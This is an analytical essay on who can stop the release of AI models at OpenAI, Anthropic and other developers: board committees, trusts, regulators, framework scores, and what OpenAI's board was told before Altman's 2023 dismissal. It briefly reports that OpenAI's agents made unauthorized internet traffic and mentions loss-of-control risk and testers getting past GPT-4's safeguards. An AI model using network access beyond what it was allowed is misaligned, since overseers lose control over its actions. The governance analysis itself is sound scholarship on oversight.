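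A different legal form may also put the same people in charge. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, reports that nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business. They have to put the mission first in one role while looking after the company's finances in the other.

Tallarita's *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) draws lessons from Altman's dismissal and return. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), he concluded that good corporate governance can help for a while, but even the most inventive structure can't permanently replace public control of catastrophic risks. He argued that it would be too late for a safety-minded board to intervene if an AI system became uncontrollable.

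Other critics think these boards have too much power. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) summarizes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, who object that investors supply the money but can't decide how far the company should sacrifice profit. They compare OpenAI and Anthropic with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board was responsible for protecting its social mission after Unilever bought it. The brand tried to stop sales in the territories Israel occupies. According to Altiorem's *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry’s risk*, several American states sold Unilever investments, and in 2022 Unilever permanently transferred the rights to the Israeli business to the local licensee. The attempt cost investors money and defeated its own purpose. An AI developer's board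 could fail in a similar way if its refusal to release a model drove the researchers to a less careful rival.

### A refusal that binds only one company

Competition can lead even a board that serves the public and has the loyalty of its staff to release a risky model. Suppose two developers each have such a model. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one releases, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both release, each gets 1. Each board does better by releasing, whatever the other does, so both release and get 1 instead of 3, even if both know all these figures.

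*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the whole industry. Each company can slow only its own work, and one that pauses alone may lose years of work without making the world safer. Directors may not know what they are competing against. According to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, Altman said in November 2026 that he didn't know whether Anthropic's approach was safe and thought Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either.

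This argument can easily become an excuse. A second dangerous model usually adds to the danger from the first, and a three-month delay gives the developer three months to improve the filter. A rival might also hold back if the developer does. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, rejects the version that executives often apply to China. In NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*, she says that trusting China won't solve anything, but that American companies shouldn't conclude from China's progress that they have no choice but to take enormous risks.

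### What counts as being able to say no

If bargaining power matters this much, a board's legal rights may reveal little about whether it can stop a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control more strictly. Identifiable people must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. They must also answer for failing to act when they should. By this definition, an evaluator who can only warn or publish doesn't have control, and neither does a director who learns of a problem after the company has published the model's weights.

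People who hold this view propose that every developer publicly answer who inside the company can block a release, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. Each answer should include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a means of stopping that someone has used or has tested in front of independent observers. If no one has used or tested it, the developer should say so. The number could be how many decisions changed after a challenge. They consider this more informative than how many releases the company stopped, because a company may stop many releases either because its directors are vigilant or because its engineers are careless.

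Heron's board could run such a test by ordering the head of deployment, without warning, to withdraw the model from a small group of users, and timing the withdrawal. This would show whether the order reached the right people and whether the software carried it out. To test whether the board could win an argument with the chief executive, it would have to order a stop that threatens an important launch, because she loses almost nothing from a brief withdrawal.

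Rosenbacke and colleagues support their proposals with fifty older examples, from football referees to bank supervisors, and acknowledge that these are "principles, not proof". Three of the authors work on tools for reviewing decisions in this way, so they have a stake in its adoption.

### The case for an outside authority

Toner and Tasha McCauley, another director who voted to dismiss Altman, wrote in The Economist in 2024 that they had come to believe AI companies could not reliably govern themselves under the pressure to make a profit. They concluded that governments therefore had to regulate the companies.

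An outside authority could change what the two developers with risky models choose. Suppose it fined a developer 2 for each release. Releasing alone would then bring 2, less than the 3 from holding back together, and releasing alongside the rival would bring −1, less than the 0 from holding back alone. Both boards would therefore hold back, and each would get 3. The researchers also couldn't defeat the authority by resigning, because it doesn't employ them.

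Toner returned to the subject in a November 2026 podcast interview, reported in Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). Asked whether Altman was trustworthy, she answered that people would be in a bad position if their hopes for the future depended on any one person being trustworthy. She wants different structures that give more people, with more perspectives, a part in the decisions. This aim is broader than the 2024 call for regulation, since better boards could also partly meet it.

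Even a director with expert knowledge may not want to rely on the board alone. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the rest of the world to judge every developer by behavior and results that outsiders can verify.

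An authority has power only within its borders. If it can fine only one of the two developers, that developer holds back and gets 0, while its foreign rival releases and gets 4. Toner accepts this limit, and told Fox News that AI systems can run on computers outside American jurisdiction. She said emergency shutdowns at several points would therefore help with some problems, but no single switch could solve them all.

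### What a regulator would not know

The strongest reply is that a regulator would know even less than the directors do. Directors at least work with the company regularly and can question its staff, while an official might first hear of a model when the developer files a report. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, giving the decision to a regulator moves it even further from the people with specific knowledge. In The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), Toner discussed the gap in knowledge between those who build AI and those who make policy. By November 2026 she thought that the gap in Washington was real but that congressional advisers knew more than people give them credit for. But an adviser can understand AI well in general and still not know that Heron's testers left out ten planted requests.

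Regulators also tend to be slow, and developers can release several models while a legislature debates one law. People close to the evidence can be slow to understand it too. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorized internet traffic in May 2026, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Officials who depended on the company's reports are unlikely to have understood it sooner.

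Outside authority can also fail, as it has in other industries. The aviation regulator let Boeing check its own 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but it never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023. A regulator that knows too little may rely on the company, but even one that knows enough may hesitate to act, as a board might.

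Hermalin and Weisbach also warn, more generally, that the imperfections of boards do not show that regulation would improve them. In economic theory, regulation does so only under fairly narrow conditions. If a better arrangement existed, they ask, why hasn't the market already produced it? This is a good question about losses that investors bear, since they will pay to avoid them. It is a weaker objection when the harm falls on outsiders, because a company can prosper without preventing it.

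A regulator can also manage with less knowledge than the reply assumes. Like a board, it can set the required tests in advance and count a missing result as a failure. It can compare several companies' reports, which no single board can do. But it would still need experts to judge the safeguards. The companies also have some bargaining power over governments, which often depend on them for government operations. Toner said the industry's spending against candidates who talked about regulating AI "didn't work very well" in the 2026 midterm elections, though it might work better another time.

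Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent team inside each developer, with an employee's access and the authority to stop a short, published list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. Developers would pay into a shared fund that finances the teams, and no developer could dismiss its own team. METR's staff at Anthropic have much of this access but no power to stop anything. The arrangement could begin with a contract, but the teams could stop actions only once enough developers had signed, so that the first to sign would not have to hold back alone. A developer facing an expensive stop could still withdraw, so Rosenbacke and colleagues think a law would eventually have to replace the contract. The team would also depend on the developer to explain what the team was seeing.

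The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen propose a more modest law that would require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. A chief executive could then no longer use her bargaining power to get rid of the committee, although she might still have a say in who sits on it.

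## What powers over releases boards hold on paper

Suppose three of a company's seven directors want to release its model Heron, three want to hold it back, and the seventh can't attend the meeting. The tie blocks the release if the company's rules require board approval, but the release goes ahead if the board can only reverse the executives' decision. The results also differ when the directors haven't read the board papers yet or never received any.

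When a release needs board approval, executives have to bring directors a proposal and some evidence before the launch. Directors who can only reverse a decision have to find out about it first. Directors don't learn about the AI model from the approval rule itself, though, and in Aghion and Tirole's economic model, an uninformed board approves whatever the executive proposes.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires its board to approve every release. OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate decides. Anthropic's chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

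| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a release? | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Must the board approve it? | No, but the board can reverse the decision and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt the release | Only if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose |
| What does the board receive? | Briefings on major releases; the SSC can require further reports | The risk report, at least when the board has to approve it |
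| Do the rules cover internal use? | In some cases | In part, because the executives' decision also covers plans for development |
| Who chooses and removes the directors? | The Foundation does so for the business; the Foundation's directors choose their own successors | The trust does so for most seats; the founders' vote normally decides the rest |

### OpenAI's rules since December 2023

OpenAI published its first rule on releases, the *Preparedness Framework*, in December 2023, a month after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman. It let the board reverse Leadership's decisions and promised directors the Safety Advisory Group's reports automatically. The current framework keeps the power to reverse decisions but gives the board's Safety and Security Committee only a right to require reports. This is weaker than automatic delivery because a director can only require a report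 after suspecting it exists.

The SSC, which OpenAI (2024) announced in *OpenAI board forms safety and security committee*, could at first only make recommendations to the full board. Altman, the chief executive, was one of its first four directors, so he helped advise the board on decisions that his own staff were making. However, five technical leaders also sat on the committee, including the heads of preparedness, security and alignment science. They knew how the tests worked and could explain them to the directors in meetings.

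In September 2024, OpenAI replaced this with a committee that had no executives. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named four members:

- Zico Kolter, the chair, who directs the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University
- Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general
- Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony

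Together with the full board, this committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with any safety concerns. The committee had become more independent but had lost the members who knew the models best. To make up for this, OpenAI promised that company leadership would brief it on the safety tests for major releases. It would also get regular reports on technical assessments and on how models behaved after release, and have regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams. This contact is probably the most useful to the directors, since it gives them a source besides the executives' briefing. The announcement doesn't specify who picks the representatives or whether an executive attends the conversations.

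OpenAI also planned to have the committee approve a single framework with clear success criteria for launches. The directors would then approve a general rule instead of each release. They would need to know less about any one model, but someone would still have to judge whether it meets the criteria. At OpenAI, staff make the initial judgments and Leadership makes the final ones.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California gave the SSC firmer legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. Under their conditions, the SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit. It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would permit it. The SSC's chair can't be a director of the business but can attend that board's meetings. On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must consider only the mission,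 not shareholders' returns. The Foundation appoints those directors and can remove them.

OpenAI can rewrite its *Preparedness Framework* at any time, but it would have to answer to two state governments if it broke these conditions. The condition about the mission partly addresses the earlier worry that a board may serve the wrong people. If Heron would earn the company 10 and cause outsiders 50 in harm, the directors are not allowed to count the 10 when they decide whether the model is safe enough.

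If the SSC halts a release, Leadership can't overrule it. But a release doesn't need the committee's consent, so Leadership has the final say on every model the committee doesn't stop. Press reports that give the SSC the "final say" over releases are therefore only partly right. In practice, a committee that is busy, divided or badly informed will let releases through.

The committee's power over internal use is also less clear than its power over releases. OpenAI's 2024 announcement gave the committee oversight of the safety processes for both development and deployment, but the power to delay applied to releases. A director who objected to the access staff had given an unreleased model could demand a report on it and raise the matter with the full board. It is harder to find a written rule that would let the committee order staff to stop using the model.

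When Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, the committee regained some of the technical knowledge it had lost. He also knows Anthropic's arrangements. In December 2023, TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* listed him among the trustees of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As an observer on the board of OpenAI's business, he hears what its directors hear but can't vote. He recuses himself from some matters, which the committee then has to handle without him.

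Christiano is unlikely to approve things out of politeness. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three years, though he calls these numbers subjective. In Adams and Ferreira's theory, a chief executive might respond to such a director by sharing less information. OpenAI's promised briefings limit how much the chief executive can withhold, but they don't cover informal warnings.

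### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October 2026 briefly describes its release process. Rohan Sharma, who works on international AI standards, reviewed the prospectus for investors in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026). According to Sharma, the company's Frontier Red Team examines each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case whether to delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use. The board's safety and risk committee helps oversee model safety and security.

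Anthropic's committee only helps with oversight, while OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) the power to delay releases. Anthropic's full board could still order a pause, since a corporation's board has authority over its chief executive. But the Anthropic committee's two known members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, would apparently have to persuade other directors first, whereas the SSC can act without the agreement of the directors of OpenAI's business.

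Anthropic's risk reports assess the dangers from its models and its plans for dealing with them. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plans for development or deployment are acceptable. Because development is included, a risk report can cover internal use as well as releases. The February 2026 report that METR criticized, for example, covered the automation of AI research, which largely happens inside the company.

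Anthropic's executives can't decide alone when the company relies heavily on the argument that a release would add little to the danger already posed by rivals' models. Both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then explicitly approve the risk report. For example, the executives might make this argument if Heron could help a moderately skilled attacker break into company networks, but a rival already sold a model nearly as good at this.

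This is a sensible place to require approval. The argument can be correct for each developer and still lead to a bad result for all of them, because each can point to the others' models. In the 2026 version of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. The trustees are better judges of this argument than the executives because they have no shares in Anthropic and so lose no money if a rival launches first.

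But somebody has to decide whether a report relies "heavily" on the argument. If the executives who write the report make that decision, they can avoid the vote by putting more weight on their safeguards and mentioning the rival's model only in passing. Sharma asks who makes sure that Anthropic obtains the approvals before it goes ahead, and how the company would settle a disagreement between management, the board and the trust. The board and the trust approve reports, each of which may cover several models, so neither necessarily votes on a particular launch.

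The trust's vote on risk reports is unusual because, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The vote comes from a company policy, which is usually much easier to change than a charter.

### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's legal form permits directors to put the public first but, as the company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains, doesn't make them directly accountable to the other people the company affects. Anthropic created the trust to supply that accountability. In 2023 the trust elected only one of five directors, a spokesperson told TheWrap.

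The size of its majority is less certain than most descriptions suggest. Before the listing, the board had seven seats. A writer on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, set out who filled them in early October:

- Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei.
- Preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi.
- The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat was vacant.

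The trust had the right to a majority of the board, but one seat was empty, leaving six directors who could split three to three. The certificate of incorporation then in force let the chief executive break a tie. If the trust's three directors had voted to hold back a model and the other three had voted to release it, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could have broken the tie in favour of release.

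The prospectus still leaves some doubt about whether the trust can fill one of its board seats alone. The new charter gives the trust the right to elect a majority of the board, but Sharma reports that this seat has additional approval requirements, and Mowshowitz calls it "trickier" than the others. If someone else can reject the trust's candidate for it, the trust is sure of filling only three of the seven seats. It would then need another party's consent to complete its majority, and that consent would be hardest to get during a dispute, when the trust most needed the majority.

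The seven founders' vote normally decides who fills the minority of seats that the trust doesn't control. They vote through a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote, however much new stock Anthropic issues. If a majority of the continuing founders can't agree on how to use it, the share's votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders, according to Popular AI. A serious disagreement among the founders about a release could therefore give outside investors more influence, at least over those seats.

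Mowshowitz's claim that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust depends on the employees' Class E shares, which have votes on special matters but no financial value. According to Mowshowitz, an employee's votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity. Employees who have pledged a lot may care more about the mission than most, so the founders can't take their support for granted. But many of them will also have worked for the founders for years, so they may side with the founders anyway.

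The trustees' backgrounds also affect what they can do. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors, according to loops. The economist Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced this in *Ben Bernanke appointed to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* and described the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported the appointment of the physicist Christopher Stubbs in October and named the national security expert Richard Fontaine as another trustee. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. Such trustees may be good at recognizing a failing chief executive, but they would need help to judge whether a risk report understates what a model can do.

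These arrangements now apply to a listed company. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November, in *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering*, that it had completed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. The buyers paid about $93.5 billion and got no control over the board, but they do get some ordinary protections. According to Financial Express's summary of the amended prospectus, most directors are independent, and only independent directors sit on the audit and compensation committees. The compensation committee could matter for releases, because monitoring in Fama and Jensen's sense includes rewards. For instance, the committee could cut the bonus of a chief executive who launched a model before the staff had finished testing it.

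### A study of twelve frameworks

Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, compared the safety frameworks of twelve developers. They drew up 65 criteria based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk, and scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion. A framework scores 0 if it doesn't mention the subject, 10 per cent if it barely acknowledges it, 50 per cent if its approach is structured but has important gaps, and 90 per cent if its approach is excellent and detailed. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the criteria on governance, another scored the rest, and two more checked all the results for consistency.

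One criterion is whether the board has a committee that oversees risk. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90 per cent on it, Anthropic scored 25 per cent, and the other nine companies scored 10 per cent or less. The table compares these scores with the overall scores and the scores for governance as a whole, which also cover things like audits and who makes decisions.

| Developer | Board risk committee | All governance criteria | Overall |
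|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 35% | 33% |
| Naver | 90% | 18% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 49% | 34% |
| Microsoft | 10% or less | 25% | 18% |
| xAI | 10% or less | 16% | 16% |
| Meta | 10% or less | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 12% | 20% |

Naver shows that a committee is of little use without the rest of a framework. It matches OpenAI on the committee, but its framework scores only 7 per cent for identifying risks and 8 per cent for dealing with them. Its directors may therefore have a clear right to oversee releases but hardly any written standard to judge them by. Anthropic, by contrast, did badly on the committee but had the best score for governance, partly because it has a Responsible Scaling Officer. The company scored 75 per cent for having an executive in charge of risk, while most of the others scored 0.

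The frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which scored 10 per cent or less, describe no board committee on AI risk in any detail. Stelling and colleagues also found that most of the twelve frameworks leave unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it, and Google DeepMind's relies heavily on optional phrases. An outsider reading such documents can't tell whether directors would hear about a dangerous model before its release, or would have to approve it.

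The boards of these four companies still have the general powers that any board has over its executives. The companies differ in who has power over the directors. Microsoft's shareholders have one vote per share and can replace the directors in the ordinary way. At Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and at Meta, founders hold special shares that give them most of the votes. Elon Musk controls xAI. At Meta and xAI, the person with the most power over the directors also runs the company, so the board could stop a release only as long as that person tolerated it. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation exist partly to avoid this situation.

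Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their method. They scored what companies had written in their frameworks, so a developer that promises a lot and ignores it would outscore one with careful directors and a short document. They also checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process works well, so a committee that meets once a year to hear a slide presentation might score about as well as one that reads the test logs. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came second on governance with 38 per cent. The study discloses this, but it is a reason to be careful with G42's rank.

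The demanding standard only partly explains the low scores. Stelling and colleagues worked out what a framework would score if it copied the best existing answer to each question. On governance, such a framework would score 75 per cent, while the median developer scores 20 per cent, a wider gap than in any other part of the study. Developers could therefore improve their governance a good deal by adopting rules that at least one competitor already has. Writing down who reports to whom is also much easier than working out how to measure the risk from a new kind of model.

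Some of the results are already out of date. The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and Anthropic published version 3 in February 2026. Anthropic's prospectus also describes a safety and risk committee, so its score of 25 per cent probably understates its current arrangements. Google, Meta and xAI, but not Microsoft, have since signed the White House Accord, which calls for an independent board committee. If those three companies publish proper rules for their committees, they should score much better on this criterion.

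### Enforcing the rules

A written power is useful only if somebody can insist on it when executives would rather go ahead. Sharma suggests three tests for a board: whether it has the authority to pause a release, whether the company can afford the pause, and what happens to anyone who bypasses the rules. Most of the documents cover only the board's authority to pause.

He suggests that before approving a launch, the board have the finance chief model whether the company could afford a 90-day delay. Anthropic would probably pass this test. Mowshowitz reports that it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. The listing then raised about $91.6 billion more for the company before fees, based on the share numbers in *Anthropic prices initial public offering* (Anthropic, 2026). Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.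 Spread evenly over seven years, that would be about $29 billion a quarter, so Anthropic could hold back a model for 90 days without running out of money, especially as it would still be selling its older ones. This would make it harder for directors to argue that the company can't afford to wait, though they might still fear losing customers to a rival.

The penalties for breaking the rules are weaker. SB-53, California's law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is also tiny for a company like Anthropic, whose revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

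Companies have departed from their frameworks. xAI had promised to share its test results, but Stelling and colleagues report that it released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually publish such results. A draft of xAI's framework also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks, and the final framework of August 2025 left them out. A board that relied on the thresholds to decide when to step in would have lost them just as they became relevant.

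Anthropic's shareholders can do little to make the company respect the trust. Sharma explains that under the trust agreement, an investor or group can sue to enforce its terms only after holding at least 10 per cent of a defined set of voting shares for a year, and must keep that holding until the case ends. Someone who bought shares on the first day of trading, 19 November 2026, could not qualify before November 2027, by which time Anthropic might have released several more models. Voting trustees, the company and the founders' vehicle have separate rights to enforce the agreement. Given the limits on shareholders, the trustees would probably have to bring the case themselves. Shareholders keep other legal remedies, but those don't directly protect the trust's powers.

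Even a court willing to hear the case would struggle to decide whether a release had betrayed the public benefit. Experts told the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. The leeway protects directors who turn down a profitable release, because investors can't easily show that the decision was wrong, but it also protects directors who approve a dangerous release and say humanity needs the product.

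OpenAI's rules have a stronger enforcer, because the attorneys general of Delaware and California can take the company to court to enforce them. But they would first have to learn of a breach. If Leadership left a failed test out of its briefing and the SSC therefore didn't use its power to halt the release, no one outside the company would see that anything had gone wrong. The committee's minutes would show only that it had heard a briefing and raised no objection.

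## What OpenAI's directors were told before November 2023, and why the dismissal failed

Outsiders rarely learn what executives left out of a board briefing. They know more than usual about what OpenAI's directors heard before November 2023 because Elon Musk, one of the company's founders, later sued it, and several of the people involved had to testify under oath.

When the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, it had six members. Three worked at the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Toner and McCauley have since accused Altman of misleading the board. Most of their complaints concern a simple kind of information advantage, since an executive could have explained each missing fact in a sentence or two, and the directors could have understood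 it without training in machine learning.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner, who was not under oath, said in her 2024 interview with The TED AI Show that nobody had told the board in advance and the directors learned about it on Twitter. Fortune (2024) quotes her wider claim that Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright to the board.

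Shivon Zilis, another director at the time of the launch, testified in May 2026 that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). This supports Toner, but Zilis has close ties to Musk, who was suing OpenAI. She works for his company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. It is also unclear when the board objected. Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* places the unrest before the launch, but directors who objected beforehand can't have first heard of the product on Twitter. Zilis's words would fit an objection after the launch just as well.

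Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, replied in The Economist in May 2024, also not under oath. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, and that the model behind it, GPT-3.5, had already been available for more than eight months. Executives could therefore have thought the launch too minor to mention. But a release decision also covers who gets a model, and ChatGPT gave this one to a much wider public. Taylor and Summers did not claim that anyone had told the directors about the launch, so they did not contradict Toner's main point.

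The executives deserve some leniency because few people expected ChatGPT to become so popular. A board that asked for notice of every small product would receive many notices it didn't need. A written rule defining major launches would have helped the directors more than a general expectation that executives keep them informed.

Brockman and Sutskever were also on the board and presumably knew about the launch. If Toner is right, they didn't tell the outside directors either, so putting insiders on a board, as Fama and Jensen recommend, does not guarantee that they will share what they know. The episode mostly supports the view that directors without knowledge have only formal power, since they can't stop a launch they haven't heard about. The board's emails and meeting papers from November 2022 would show which directors knew, and when.

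### Approvals by the joint safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that reviewed new models before release. OpenAI's directors could ask whether the safety board had approved a model instead of judging it themselves, but this worked only if they got a true answer.

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The claim comes from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter. Al-Sibai reports in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that Hagey drew on dozens of interviews with insiders, who were not under oath.

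Taylor and Summers rejected the former directors' claims as a whole, and Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) reported that they called Altman "highly forthcoming". They were describing their own dealings with him, which began after his return. A chief executive who has just survived a dismissal has good reason to be open with the new directors, so their description is weak evidence of what he told the former directors.

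The closest sworn evidence concerns a later model. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reports that when a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, Murati answered "no". Lawyers' questions in another deposition suggest that the model was GPT-4 Turbo. Murati was describing what Altman told her, not what he told the directors. Her testimony makes the story about the three enhancements more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

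This dispute would be the easiest to settle, because it would require only the safety board's list of approvals and the minutes of the meeting at which Altman described them. It also best supports the view that someone can bring the board the information it lacks, since an internal auditor with access to the list could have corrected a false statement within a day.

Even with a correct list, the directors would not have known whether the reviews were any good. According to Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. A director who heard of three approvals might therefore have been too reassured even if all three were real.

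### The test in India

Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India before the model's release, reportedly without the joint safety board's approval. According to Windows Central's summary of Hagey's account, an employee told one of the outside directors about the test after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it.

Microsoft told The New York Times in 2024 that its tests in India had not used GPT-4, but then confirmed that some had used an early version of it and that the safety board had approved them only afterwards. Neither statement was under oath, but Microsoft had no obvious reason to admit to a breach that hadn't happened, so the tests almost certainly went ahead without prior approval. It is less clear whether Altman knew about the test at the time of the meeting. Microsoft's messages to OpenAI from that period could show when he found out.

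*Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the Indian test among the red flags that led to the dismissal. It also reports McCauley's sworn testimony that Altman was not forthcoming enough for OpenAI's unusual structure to work. Her testimony supports the general complaint, but the account of the meeting depends on Hagey's reporting.

If Altman did know, his silence would have been harder for the directors to deal with than a false statement. Toner could check a claim that the safety board had approved three enhancements, but there was no claim about India to check, and the directors didn't know there was anything to ask about. Dye's model describes the same problem. The directors found out about India only because an employee happened to mention it.

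### The Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund invests in young AI companies. Toner said on The TED AI Show, again not under oath, that Altman hadn't told the board he owned the fund, even though he constantly described himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. According to Hagey, a director overheard someone complaining about the fund at a dinner party in the summer of 2023, and the board then asked questions for months before learning who owned it.

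OpenAI accepts that Altman legally owned the fund. In a reply not made under oath, it said that putting the fund in his name had been the quickest way to start it, that the arrangement was temporary, and that he had made no money from it. He gave up control in 2024.

If OpenAI is right, Altman had no financial motive to hide the fund, and the silence may have been carelessness. The directors still needed to know about it because, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, directors who don't know of an executive's interest will trust the executive's advice too much. The fund had nothing to do with any particular release, but it could have affected how the directors judged all of them. The fund's legal papers would show whether Altman stood to gain, and his conflict-of-interest declarations would show what he had disclosed.

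The directors could also have found out more for themselves. According to a note by Gwern, Nathan Labenz, an outside tester of GPT-4, had the impression that the board didn't know how people could get past the model's safeguards and had not tried the model before its early release. If this one tester was right, the directors neglected a source of information that didn't depend on anyone's honesty, since they could have asked for a login and spent an evening testing the model.

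### What a law firm and a jury decided

After Altman's return, the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the dismissal. Taylor and Summers chaired the committee in charge, and Fortune (2025) describes Summers as having conducted the review. OpenAI published a summary on 8 March 2024. The lawyers held dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances, or what it had told investors and customers. They also found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require it to remove him.

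Taylor and Summers used these findings to answer Toner and McCauley. Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, objects that the old board had never claimed there was an immediate safety problem. Its stated complaint was about candor. In a statement that Fortune (2023) quoted, Toner had written that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company and that the directors had not wanted to slow its work. The lawyers' conclusion is compatible with hers, because a board can lose trust in a chief executive who misreports safety approvals even if it considers the product safe.

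The summary settles none of the four disputes because it doesn't cover what Altman told the directors about ChatGPT, the enhancements, India or the fund. OpenAI published no full report. A "breakdown of trust" could mean that Altman misled the directors or that they misjudged him. Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, so a finding that he had to leave would have been awkward for them. Sutskever later testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, though he was too far removed from the review to judge its quality.

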